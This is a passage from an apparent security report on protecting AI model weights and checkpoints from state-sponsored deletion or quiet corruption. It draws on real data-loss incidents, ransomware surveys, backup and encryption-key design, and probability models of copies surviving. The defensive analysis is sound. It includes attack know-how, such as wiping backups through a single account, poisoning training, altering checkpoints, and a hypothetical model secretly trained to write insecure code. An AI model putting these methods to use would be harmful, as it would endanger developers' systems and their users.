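The attackers also may not have tried very hard to destroy the last copy. Komarov thought that the hackers at Kyivstar wanted to destroy whatever infrastructure they could and sow chaos, and Vitiuk's account of repeated strikes fits that aim. ESET's researchers thought that Sandworm's attacks on grain and logistics companies were meant to weaken the Ukrainian economy. A week's outage serves these aims even if the victim has an offline backup. A state that wanted to delete a rival's model would have to put far more effort into finding backups, and the public record does not show how well a determined search would do. The attack on the registers may have been the one case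 of such a search, but the hackers' and the government's accounts of it cannot both be complete.

Ukraine's defenders were also more practised and better prepared than most. Komarov said that Ukrainian operators had faced constant attacks since the war began. In the Estonian Information System Authority's interview *SSSCIP chief*, Oleksandr Potii, the head of Ukraine's cyber defence agency, counts at least 11 internet providers that suffered destructive attacks in 2023. Kyivstar had 50 people working on security, according to Komarov, and the state kept its register data in several locations. Kyivstar still lost servers, though a Ukrainian security official told Kyiv Post that the authorities had warned the company of threats five months earlier. A less prepared company might recover more slowly, or find that nobody had checked its backups for years.

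Hackers and governments both have reasons to exaggerate. Life.ru's Russian article *Выжженная земля* ("Scorched Earth") reports a security company's finding that 76% of critical attacks on Russian organisations in 2025 aimed at total destruction. The figure appears to combine ransomware (44%) and wipers (32%). Some ransomware attackers will sell the decryption key, so 76% probably overstates the share of attacks meant purely to destroy. A Russian official quoted in the article says the attackers no longer ask for a ransom, but he has an interest in describing pro-Ukrainian hackers as vandals.

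Victims, by contrast, have an incentive to play down or conceal the damage. Kyivstar at first denied that the attack had destroyed any computers or servers. Detector Media's *Fake Russian hackers allegedly destroyed thousands of Kyivstar computers and servers*, a Ukrainian fact-check, relied largely on the company's word when it called Solntsepek's claims fake. The SBU and Komarov contradicted Kyivstar's denial within weeks. The justice ministry at first blamed the registers' outage on a failure in its network infrastructure. Poland took more than seven months to publish what had happened at its second heat plant. The Ukrainian grain company's name and the extent of its losses are still secret, and outsiders know of the attack only because ESET described it more than a year later.

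Millions of people noticed the outages at Kyivstar and the justice ministry, so neither could hide them, and the return of service showed that much of their data had survived. Outsiders would have no similar way to tell whether an AI company had lost an unreleased model, because its customers would still be using the older one and the company could explain the missing release as an ordinary delay.

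## Cases in which the backups were lost too

Criminals, fires and faulty software have come much closer than any known state attack to destroying every copy of an owner's data. Most victims thought they had several independent copies, then learned that all of them depended on a single account, building or program.

### One account over every copy

Code Spaces stored source code for software developers on Amazon's cloud. In June 2014 an intruder took over the control panel for its Amazon account and tried to extort money. According to the company's statement in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (2014), the intruder lacked the private keys needed to log in to its machines. But the panel let him delete machines, disks and backups without logging in to them. When the company changed the panel's passwords, he came back through extra logins he had created in advance and started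 deleting. By the end of the 12-hour attack, he had deleted all the disk snapshots, the file storage and several of the machines.

Code Spaces also lost some or all of its "offsite" backups, presumably because the same control panel managed them. Some data survived, but the company stopped trading, according to *Resilience is not backup*, a commentary on the case. The private keys would have stopped a spy from reading the machines' contents but did not prevent deletion. The intruder began deleting only when the company tried to lock him out, so a defender who acts too early can trigger the loss.

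In August 2023, attackers encrypted the disks of every server at CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, along with its primary and secondary backup systems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*. SecurityWeek reports that CloudNordic was moving to a new data centre, and the move connected previously separate servers to its internal network. The attackers, who had probably infected some of those servers earlier, could then reach the central administration and backup systems. CloudNordic refused to pay the ransom, and TechTarget quotes its announcement that most of its customers had lost all their data. The secondary backup system didn't help because the attackers could reach both backup systems from the same network.

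The loss at VFEmail, an American email provider, is harder to explain. On 11 February 2019 an intruder formatted the disks of all its American servers, including the backup servers, and did not ask for a ransom. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reports that VFEmail also caught the intruder formatting a server in the Netherlands. WeLiveSecurity (2019) quotes the company as saying that its virtual machines did not all share one login, and that stolen passwords alone could not explain the attack. An intruder who controlled the software that runs the virtual machines could have destroyed them without logging in to any of them, but the reports do not establish that this happened.

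Some of VFEmail's data survived in places the intruder had missed or could not reach. The company that hosted the Dutch servers had its own intact backups, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hit VFEmail, wipe US servers and backups*. Six days after the attack, VFEmail found an old backup server, last updated in August 2016, and restored the mail on it. Digital Watch's *VFEmail almost loses 18 years' worth of user data* reports that VFEmail still hoped to recover the two and a half years of mail since then.

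UniSuper, a large Australian pension fund, lost two copies of its systems at once in 2024 without any attack. It ran the systems on Google's cloud and kept duplicates in two regions. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) explained that deleting its subscription had removed both. Google Cloud later traced the deletion to a setting its staff had left blank in an internal tool, so the system gave the service a one-year term and deleted it when the year ended. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one and got no warning.

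The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) credits UniSuper's recovery to a backup it kept with another company. Google says that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived and helped. Both sets were outside the subscription that Google had deleted. Even so, members waited about two weeks for full service, according to Notebookcheck. The Pragmatic Engineer also reports that in May 2026 Google took the cloud company Railway offline by blocking its account. Although this was only an outage, it shows that a provider can cut off a customer's access to every copy in one account without deleting anything.

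### One building

In March 2021 a fire destroyed SBG2, a Strasbourg data centre building owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud, and disrupted about 65,000 customers. Many of those who lost data had not bought the optional backup, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*.

Other customers had paid for backups and still lost their data. Bati Courtage, a small French company, paid extra for automatic backups, which OVHcloud's terms promised to keep physically separate from the customer's server. The company repeatedly asked for its backups. Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data* reports that, nearly a month after the fire, OVHcloud admitted the backups had been in the same building as the server. OVHcloud also advertised that it copied each backup three times, which would have protected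 the data against a failed disk but not against the fire.

Bluepad, which sells project management software, had arranged its own backup. It thought its live system was in one OVHcloud building, SBG1, and its backup in another, SBG2. After the fire, OVHcloud told Bluepad that both had been in SBG2, according to Blocks and Files. Bluepad alleged that OVHcloud had not given it the correct locations. Bluepad and Bati Courtage both won in court, but their awards together came to about €250,000, while Bati Courtage alone had claimed more than €6.5 million.

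### One program with permission to delete

Kyoto University lost research data in December 2021 because of a faulty update to a script from HPE, which had supplied its supercomputer. The script was meant to delete old log files, but it deleted almost every file older than ten days on a large storage system, The Stack reports. HPE accepted full responsibility.

The deletions at Kyoto University lasted about 43 hours and removed 34 million files, about 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups (Kyoto University, 2021). The university could restore the files of ten groups from backups but not those of the other four, so the permanent loss was smaller than the 77 terabytes reported in headlines.

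The university then suspended its backups while it made sure that the error could not happen again. It began to resume them on 31 January 2022, more than six weeks after the deletions stopped. During the suspension, anyone who relied only on the university's backups had no protection for new work. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* also advised users that they might need to copy important files to another system themselves.

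### Backups that did not work, and data nobody backed up

In a French court case, a mistake during maintenance erased all the data on a company's server, and the regular backups turned out to be unusable, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A test restore beforehand would probably have revealed the fault. The company lost €150,000 but received €7,280, because its contract limited compensation to one year's fees.

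The South Korean government lost a large store of documents because it had no backup of them. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took down 96 systems. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that all but one had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* puts the number of G-Drive users at 125,000, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* puts it at 191,000.

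The Asia Business Daily reports that G-Drive was too large and too slow to back up externally. This is a weak excuse, since 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. If the system could supply one gigabyte a second, the first full copy would take about ten days, and later backups would need only new and changed files.

### How often ransomware crews reach the backups

Ransomware crews attack backups because a victim who can restore its files has less reason to pay. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* analyses a survey of 2,974 victims that the security company Sophos commissioned in early 2024. Attackers had tried to compromise the backups of 94% of them, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Among victims with compromised backups, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of the others. Attempts on backups succeeded least often, 30% of the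 time, against IT, technology and telecoms companies, the group most like an AI developer.

The table compares newer surveys by Veeam (*From Risk to Resilience*, 2025), Rubrik (2025) and Sophos (*The State of Ransomware 2026*, 2026). All three companies sell protection against the attacks they measure, so they have an interest in reporting alarming figures.

| Survey | What the company sells | Who answered | Damage to backups | What victims recovered |
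|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, 2025 | Backup software | 1,300 organisations, 900 of them victims | Attackers targeted 89% of victims' backups and on average altered or deleted 34% of the backup storage | 19% could not recover their data |
| Rubrik, 2025 | Backup and recovery products | Over 1,600 managers, number of victims not given | Partly compromised at 74% of victims, completely at 35% | Not given |
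| Sophos, 2026 | Security software and services | 2,158 victims, 1,214 of them with encrypted data | Not given | 66% of those with encrypted data used backups, and 2% got nothing back |

Rubrik's two percentages add up to more than 100, so the 74% probably includes the 35%. Even then, complete compromise at more than a third of victims is hard to reconcile with Sophos's finding that only 2% got nothing back, unless many of the victims Rubrik surveyed paid for a key. That is possible, since 86% said they had paid. But in Veeam's survey, 17% of organisations paid and still could not recover their data, and another 2% did not pay and could not recover it.

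Veeam's 19% and Sophos's 2% also measure different things. Sophos counted only victims who got no data back, while a victim who recovered half might have told Veeam that it could not recover its data. Partial loss seems to be common. Veeam (2025) reported that only 10% of victims had recovered more than 90% of their data. In Veeam's 2026 survey, 28% of victims restored everything, according to Compare the Cloud. The figure was 15% in a survey by the software company OpenText, according to BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low*.

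These surveys can also miss the worst cases, because a company that closed, as Code Spaces did, is unlikely to respond. The records of Mandiant, Google's security firm, have a different bias, because the victims who hire it have probably suffered worse attacks than most. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that ransomware crews in Mandiant's 2025 investigations deleted backups from cloud storage and attacked the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that crews had targeted the systems that run virtual machines in 43% of these ransomware cases, up from 29% in 2024. Kutscher does not say how often the crews succeeded.

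This evidence does not give a reliable success rate for a state trying to delete a model. A state with one target has more reason to persist than criminals, who can give up on a difficult victim and try another. It would also have to destroy the last usable copy, whereas criminals only need to damage enough backups to make a victim pay. Most of the victims in these surveys had many more ordinary files to protect than an AI company has files of model weights. Sophos, for example, surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees.

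### Which causes could affect an AI developer

The risk depends on whether the model is still in training.

| Cause of loss | Checkpoints of a run in progress | Weights of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| One account over every copy | Plausible, because the same administrators often control all of them | Plausible if staff log in to every cloud through one identity server |
| One building | Plausible until someone sends a copy elsewhere | Unlikely once several data centres serve the model |
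| One automatic process | Plausible, because training software already deletes old checkpoints | Plausible for models kept in shared storage |
| Backups that do not work | Unlikely for recent checkpoints, which the run reloads after failures | Unlikely for a model in service, possible for a copy nobody has opened |
| No backup at all | Plausible for the newest checkpoints | Unlikely |

A developer has little reason to leave finished weights without a backup. The two-terabyte model described earlier is less than 1/400 the size of G-Drive, and another hard drive costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. A developer might be more tempted to save money on old checkpoints. An archive of daily checkpoints from a three-month run would be larger than G-Drive, so a developer might keep only one copy.

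The Kyoto script deleted files that had not changed for more than ten days. A finished model's weights never change, so a similar fault in an AI company's storage would delete them but spare the newest checkpoint of a run in progress. A company that kept copies only on that system could lose its released models.

Control through one account is the most serious of these risks, because the files' small size and high value do not reduce it. A single command can delete the files however valuable they are, and their value gives attackers more reason to try. AI companies also regularly open new clusters and move checkpoints between data centres. Each move can create a temporary connection like the one that exposed CloudNordic's backups, and an intruder already inside may only have to wait for it.

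The victims in these cases often kept some useful data, such as VFEmail's older messages or the files of ten of Kyoto's research groups. An email archive is still mostly usable after losing a tenth of its messages, but a model missing a tenth of its weights files would probably not run. If the attack had also destroyed the older checkpoints, the developer might have to train the missing parts again.

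## Offline and geographically separate backups, and the odds that one survives

A finished model is small and never changes, so a developer can easily afford several backups. It is harder to make sure that no single event, person or password can reach every copy, and most of the owners who lost everything had failed to do this.

### Five copies that fail for different reasons

A developer could keep five copies of a finished model, with different people looking after each one. The working copy is in the developer's main cloud account. One immutable backup is in another region of the same cloud, and another is with a different cloud company, in an account that cannot be accessed through the developer's identity server. The last two copies are on drives in vaults, one run by the developer's own staff and one by an outside firm in another country.

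The table shows what would happen to each copy in five kinds of disaster, assuming that nobody had undermined the arrangement beforehand.

| Copy | An intruder controls the identity server | A missile destroys the main site | The main cloud company deletes the account | A custodian sabotages the company's vault | An attack destroys the only encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survives | Unreadable |
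| Immutable backup, same cloud, other region | Survives | Survives | Lost | Survives | Unreadable |
| Immutable backup, second cloud company | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Unreadable |
| Drive in the company's vault | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost | Unreadable |
| Drive in an outside firm's vault abroad | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Unreadable |

Apart from the loss of the key, none of these disasters costs the company more than two copies.

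Distance between backups matters because one military campaign can hit several sites. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, says Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones on 1 March 2026. It calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. If a developer had kept one copy in each country, both would have been within range of the same attacker. Storing copies in separate buildings in one region protects against a fire, but they need to be much farther apart to survive a war.

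The American Security Project focuses mainly on keeping AI services running, which means duplicating power, cooling and chips at every site. A backup of the weights needs only a shelf in a secure room, so a developer can spread backups much more widely than clusters.

### Keeping one copy disconnected

A common rule for backups is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. In *Offline backups in an online world*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, James L points out that the rule does not require any copy to be offline. A company could follow it and still leave all three copies within reach of one intruder. CISA's *Ransomware Guide* recommends offline, encrypted backups of critical data.

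During a training run, staff have to keep reconnecting an offline backup to save newer checkpoints, and an intruder may be waiting for that moment. Staff can solve most of this problem by alternating between two sets of drives, connecting one on even days and the other on odd days, so that one set is always in the vault. If an intruder wipes the connected set, the owner still has a checkpoint from the day before.

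### Locks, delays and alarms

The cloud copies depend on rules that the storage service enforces. The most detailed public advice on these rules is the NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (November 2024). The NCSC wrote it with criminals in mind, and it gives no figures on how well the measures work, but most of them would also hinder a state.

The strictest rule is immutability, which means a backup can't be changed or deleted until a set date. That date is normally a compromise, because keeping everything forever would cost too much. Finished weights are small enough that a company could set the date ten years ahead, but it might keep checkpoints for only a few months.

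A weaker protection is soft deletion, in which the service hides a deleted file but keeps it for a set period in an area the customer's own accounts cannot touch. An intruder can still destroy the file by deleting it if nobody notices before the period ends. The NCSC therefore recommends alarms for mass deletions, changed retention periods and backups that stop running. The alarms have to reach the owner by a route that still works when the owner's systems are down.

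The NCSC also suggests blocking destructive requests from all customer accounts, even administrators' accounts. If the owner needs to delete something, the owner and the provider confirm it through a separate channel they agreed on earlier. An intruder would then have to compromise that channel too. A similar arrangement, such as a passphrase kept on paper and checked by phone, would let the owner back in if the intruder had disabled all the company's logins.

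The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them, advice that applies especially well to training runs. If a backup store keeps only the last five files, as training software often does with checkpoints, an intruder can push out every good checkpoint by saving five junk files, without sending a delete command. If the store keeps everything from the past thirty days, the junk files take up space but don't displace the good checkpoints.

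These rules don't bind the company that runs the storage, which is the main reason to use a second company as well. A provider's staff or software can still delete a customer's data by mistake, as happened to UniSuper at Google, and a state might pressure a provider or plant someone inside it.

### Testing that a copy works

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the American standards agency, addresses the protection of models more directly than the general advice does. It recommends protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. NIST intends these backups for rapid recovery from poisoned data or a compromised model, but they also serve for recovery from deletion. It gives backups the middle of its three priority ratings for organisations securing their AI systems.

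HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, has a longer list that includes the code used to create, train and run models, the data used to adapt them, and their settings. Most of these items are much smaller than the weights. Even the training data may not be very large. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's took up more than ten terabytes, though data that includes images and video would take up far more.

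Owners find out whether a backup works by restoring it. Google's advice on destructive attacks, as TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes* describes it, is to test both how long recovery takes and whether the data is intact. For model weights, a drill could go as follows:

1. Staff fetch a drive from a vault and connect it to a machine that has no network connection.
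2. They decrypt the files with the backup key, not with the key server they use every day.
3. They compute the files' digital fingerprint and compare it with the one recorded when training ended.
4. They load the model, run a fixed set of test questions and compare the scores with the original ones.

For a checkpoint, they would also resume training for a few steps and check that the model's error matched the original run's log. A small team could probably do all this in a day or two. A drill would reveal a dead drive, a missing key or a vault that no longer held what the records listed.

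### Restoring the weights and rebuilding the machines

Copying the weights back is the quick part of a recovery. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, 2 terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes and a 12-terabyte checkpoint takes about 2 hours 40 minutes. A single hard disk that reads 250 megabytes a second would need more than 13 hours to supply the checkpoint, but five disks that each held a fifth of it could keep up with the link. Fetching a drive from a vault abroad might add a day or two.

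According to NIST, recovering from an AI incident can be as simple as restoring data from a backup, updating software or changing login details. Harder cases involve returning to an older version of the system, and the hardest may require retraining the model completely. A developer with one good copy of its weights avoids retraining, but still needs trusted machines to run them.

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote *CI Fortify* (2025) for operators of services such as power and water. It calls on them to prove that they can rebuild their vital systems completely, even if intruders may still be inside or the ordinary backups are missing or no longer trustworthy. Operators would need offline, tested copies of firmware, configuration and processes, and spare equipment that staff can reach quickly.

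An AI developer would need clean copies of the operating system for its cluster, the firmware for its chips and network switches, and the software that schedules jobs and manages storage. It would also need a way for staff to log in without the old identity server. Staff would probably restore accounts first, then the network and storage, then the computing machines, and load the weights last, in case an intruder was still in the network.

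No one seems to have published an account of rebuilding a large AI cluster after an attack. Maersk took nine days to recover its account directory and Kyivstar took eight to return to full service, each with a great deal of help, so a week or more is a reasonable guess if the attackers damaged the cluster's control software. If they deleted only the files, the developer could be working again the same day, although a careful developer would first want to know how the intruders got in.

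A war would make recovery harder. The Australian guidance asks operators to be able to run vital systems for three months while cut off from other networks. In May 2026 CISA started an American programme with the same name. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, CISA tells operators to plan for weeks to months of isolation and to assume that internet connections, suppliers and service providers may be unreliable. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) reports that CISA also wants operators to practise replacing systems.

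On those assumptions, the developer might be unable to download an intact copy held at a second cloud company, so at least one drive should be somewhere staff can reach by road. The developer should also store the outside software that its cluster downloads whenever someone rebuilds a machine.

### The encryption keys

Each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model. If a spy had a 2% chance of stealing any given copy, and the thefts were independent, the chance that at least one of five copies would be stolen would be about 10%. The usual protection is encryption, which makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key. RAND's recommended security controls for AI include encrypting model weights, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gives similar advice for the data used in AI systems.

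Encryption makes theft harder but creates a new way to lose the model. Storage services typically encrypt each file with its own key, then encrypt those keys with a master key, commonly 256 bits long. If the master key exists in only one system, an attacker who destroys it makes every copy of the model unreadable, including those in untouched vaults. The NCSC notes that, for backups in general, an attacker who can delete or modify the key does not need to delete the data.

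Staff can also lose a key during routine key replacement by deleting an old one that is still needed to decrypt a drive in a vault. Nobody would notice until the next recovery drill, or until the company needed the drive. Some key services delay deletions by days or weeks so that staff can catch such mistakes. The delay also helps against an intruder who tries to delete keys, provided that somebody is watching for deletions.

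Backing up the encryption key on paper costs almost nothing, because its 32 bytes fit on one line. The NCSC suggests that services let customers print a master key as text or as a square barcode and keep it in a safe. The paper should not be in the same vault as the encrypted drive, because a burglar who took both could decrypt the model.

Keeping a paper copy of the backup key conflicts with some advice on secrecy. RAND's ban on recovering lost keys at SL5 would rule it out. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from several government agencies, recommends immutable backup storage but also advises organisations to be able to delete models and keys irretrievably once a process that exposed them has finished. This is sensible for temporary copies, but an intruder who gained control of the deletion tool could also use it on permanent ones, so the tool should not be able to delete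 the backup keys.

Secret sharing is a compromise between protecting a key from theft and protecting it from destruction. It splits the key into pieces, called shares, so that any chosen number of them can rebuild the key and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. If a company creates *n* shares and needs *k* of them, a thief has to steal *k*, while a saboteur has to destroy *n* − *k* + 1. If any three of five shares are enough, the thief and the saboteur each need to get three. If any two of the five are enough, the thief needs two and the saboteur needs four. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so a company can make the key harder to destroy only by making it easier to steal or by finding more people to hold shares.

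Splitting a key also helps less against a very capable attacker, because it protects the key well only when each share is already hard to reach. If the attacker has an even chance of destroying each share, a key that needs three of its five shares is lost half the time, which is no better than a single copy. If the chance is one in ten for each share, the key is lost less than 1% of the time.

### The odds that one copy survives

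A simple formula shows why the number of copies matters less than how they can fail. Suppose that there are *n* copies and that an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, meaning that destroying one copy makes it no easier to destroy another, the chance of losing them all is

$$P(\text{all lost}) = p^n$$

With five copies and an even chance of destroying each, this is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%.

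Now add a shared failure, such as the loss of the only master key, that happens with probability *c* and destroys every copy at once. If it does not happen, which has probability 1 − *c*, the attacker still has to destroy the copies one by one. The chance of total loss becomes

$$P(\text{all lost}) = c + (1 - c)\,p^n$$

With *c* = 0.1, the chance of losing all five copies rises from 3% to about 13%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of copies when *p* is 0.5.

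| Number of copies | No shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure | 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.4% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

In the last column, going from five copies to ten lowers the chance of losing every copy by less than three percentage points, and no number of further copies of the same kind can bring it below 10%. Adding a sixth copy that the shared failure cannot affect lowers it from 12.8% to 6.4%, even if the attacker would still have an even chance of destroying that copy by other means.

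A developer can estimate *c* by listing the events that would each destroy every copy and adding up their probabilities. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that an intruder reaches all the copies through the identity server, a 3% chance that the company loses its only master key, and a 2% chance that an attacker exploits a software flaw shared by all the storage systems, so *c* is about 10%. Moving one copy out of the identity server's reach removes the first risk and cuts *c* to about 5%.

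Shared software flaws are the hardest risk to remove, because different cloud companies often rely on some of the same programs. RAND cites its earlier finding that flaws known only to the people exploiting them typically stayed hidden from outsiders for five years. It also argues that an attacker with fifty such flaws is a different kind of threat from one with two. A drive on a shelf runs no software, so it adds no risk of this kind until someone connects it.

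The independence assumption can also fail when no single event destroys all the copies, because the owner does not know how skilled the attacker is, and a skilled attacker is more likely to destroy each copy. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of destroying each copy, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance for each copy is still 50%. But a strong attacker destroys all five copies 59% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the overall chance of total loss is about 30%, roughly ten times the 3% calculated by assuming independence.

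Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *c* for a state attack on an AI developer, so the formulas are useful for comparing two backup plans but not for forecasting the odds that a copy survives.

### What the attacker does not know

The formulas also overstate the attacker's chances, because they assume that the attacker knows about every copy. If there is a 20% chance that some researcher has a complete copy missing from the company's records, an attacker working from those records can succeed at most 80% of the time, however skilled the attack. If three teams each have an independent 20% chance of holding such a copy, the maximum falls to 51%. This obstacle disappears only if the company controls its copies tightly, as RAND advises.

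The attacks on the copies would also have to happen at nearly the same time. Once a company discovers that someone has deleted its working copy, it will check its other copies, guard the vaults and change its logins. A command can delete online files in many countries within minutes, but only people on site or a weapon can destroy a drive in a vault. An attacker who started with the vaults would risk someone noticing the missing drives before the online attack began.

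To destroy the copies in the vaults, a state would have to bribe or threaten custodians, break in, or bomb the buildings. Each is riskier for the state than hacking from its own territory. Suppose each of two vaults requires two people to open it, and a recruiter has a 30% chance of winning over any one custodian. The chance of winning over all four is less than 1%, and any custodian who refuses may report the approach. Burglary would avoid the custodians but would have to succeed in two countries at once.

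An attacker that destroyed every copy would have trouble confirming it. An empty folder or a satellite photograph of a burnt data centre cannot show whether a copy survived elsewhere. The owner has no reason to announce whether a drive in a bank vault still works. It could falsely claim to have recovered, or hide a recovery to avoid another attack. The attacker would need a spy inside the company to find out, and the company would probably be looking for spies after the attack.

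### The strongest case for total deletion

These obstacles assume a developer with several well-separated copies. Some projects would be much easier targets.

The most dangerous attacker is a trusted insider, who already knows where the copies are and may be allowed to delete them. The American Security Project notes that no American federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to AI data centres. It also cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as common as breaches by outsiders. Those figures probably include theft and carelessness as well as sabotage, so they don't measure how often insiders would try to destroy a model.

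Limiting the number of insiders does not fully solve the problem. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which some insisted on and others thought unnecessary or impractical. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of being a saboteur, a group of 200 would contain at least one about 18% of the time, and a group of 20 about 2% of the time. But each person in a small group is likely to control more of the copies. An administrator who manages every backup is a single point of failure for all of them, even if that person is very unlikely to be disloyal.

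The most dangerous insider is the engineer who designed the backup system. That person could write the records, hold the keys, choose the vaults, and make the copies useless long before anyone needed them. A company can guard against this by putting different people in charge of each copy and having someone other than the designer run the recovery drills. An insider would then need accomplices and would have to keep the sabotage hidden through every test.

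A secret project with few copies is also vulnerable. At RAND's SL5, security takes such priority over availability that staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a working system. A project that applied this rule strictly to backup drives might keep two copies in one building, under keys that nobody could recover. If there were a 30% chance that a single failure destroyed both copies, and the attacker otherwise had an even chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of total loss would be about 48%.

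Secrecy would also protect such a project, because an attacker would first have to find it and get inside. The people RAND consulted disagreed about how hard that would be. Some thought that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced state operations, while others thought that RAND's measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let a secret project send encrypted drives to a second site by courier, so strict secrecy does not require keeping every copy in one place.

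The third opportunity comes during training, when all the recent checkpoints may be in one building. The damage from a strike depends on how often the developer sends a checkpoint off-site. If it does so every week, an attacker who strikes at a random moment destroys three and a half days of training on average, and one who knows the schedule can destroy almost seven. A missile would also destroy the chips, and losing them would probably delay the developer more than losing the days of training.

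An attacker would have the best chance against a secret training run in a single building, with no checkpoints elsewhere and one administrator in charge of storage and keys. A state that had recruited that administrator could probably delete the model, and would know that it had. The attack would fail if someone else had taken an encrypted copy to another city the week before and left the key with a third person. A well-run project should take this cheap precaution, but organisations do neglect such things, as the South Korean government did with G-Drive.

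## Silent corruption of weights and checkpoints

An attacker who deletes a model fails if one copy survives, but if an attacker quietly alters the model, the backup system can save the altered version in new backups. Once the last backup from before the change expires, the owner has no copy that it has good reason to believe is unaltered, however many copies remain.

### Backups that preserve the damage

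The table compares three ways of keeping 12-terabyte checkpoints from a three-month run and shows how much training the developer would have to repeat after an alteration.

| What the developer keeps | Storage needed | Alteration noticed after 6 hours | Alteration noticed after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last five checkpoints, saved every 19 minutes | 60 TB | No clean copy | No clean copy |
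| One a day for the past 30 days | 360 TB | Up to 30 hours | No clean copy |
| One a week for the whole run | About 160 TB | Just over 7 days | Up to 52 days |

The five latest checkpoints go back little more than an hour and a half. The weekly archive takes less than half the storage of the thirty daily checkpoints and goes back much further, but restoring from it loses more training when the developer notices the corruption quickly. A developer could keep both the daily checkpoints and the weekly archive.

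Making these backups immutable would not solve the problem, because immutability preserves whatever the developer saved, including a checkpoint that someone altered before the backup.

A developer can restore the finished weights from an immutable copy, however late they notice a change to the working copy. But if the attacker interfered with training, the immutable copy contains the damaged model. If the attacker poisoned the training data before the run began, the developer may have no clean checkpoint.

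Corruption of a model can go unnoticed for a long time. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, describes a hypothetical coding model that foreign agents have secretly trained to write insecure software. In this scenario, the developer finds out nine months after releasing the model.

### Altering a model, a checkpoint or the training

An attacker who can change a finished model's files might add small random amounts to its weights or set some of them to zero. The model would then give worse answers, which the company's testers or customers could notice. A language model's loss is the standard measure of its error in predicting the next word. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers log the loss of their checkpoints, so a sudden rise from added noise would stand out, and that zeroed weights are easy to see in the file.

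A more worrying attack is to train a doctored version of the model separately and swap it for the real one. A good substitute could match the original's test scores, so the developer would have to check the files' digital fingerprint to catch it. Either way, a developer with a clean copy can reload it, so altering a finished model causes little lasting delay.

A checkpoint is a better target because later training builds on it, and a run often reloads its latest checkpoint after an interruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If an attacker altered the newest checkpoint, the run might well load it within hours.

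Badly altered weights would make the loss jump as soon as training resumed, and engineers tend to watch a run closely after a restart. Changes to the optimizer state would be harder to notice, because a model does not use it to answer questions and testing the checkpoint's answers would not reveal them. The harm would probably be limited, because with common settings old values mostly drop out of one of Adam's running averages after about ten steps and out of the other after a few thousand. Until then, weight updates of the wrong size could still do damage.

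An attacker can also interfere with the software, data or chips during training, without touching the saved files. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest corrupting gradients, poisoning the data or disrupting the software that handles faulty chips. They expect the finished model to perform disappointingly. Every checkpoint from such a run would still match its fingerprint, because the file would accurately record the flawed model.

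Researchers who predict how the loss should fall, usually from smaller test runs, are the most likely to notice. But if they ran those tests on the same tampered software, they would expect too little of the main run.

### One bit can ruin a model or change almost nothing

How much an alteration harms a model depends heavily on which bits it changes. A common 16-bit format for weights, called bfloat16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's rough size) and seven for its digits. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, a study of calculation errors during training, give the effect of flipping one exponent bit from 0 to 1. If *j* is the bit's position, counting from 0 for the lowest, the number grows by a factor of

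$$2^{2^j}$$

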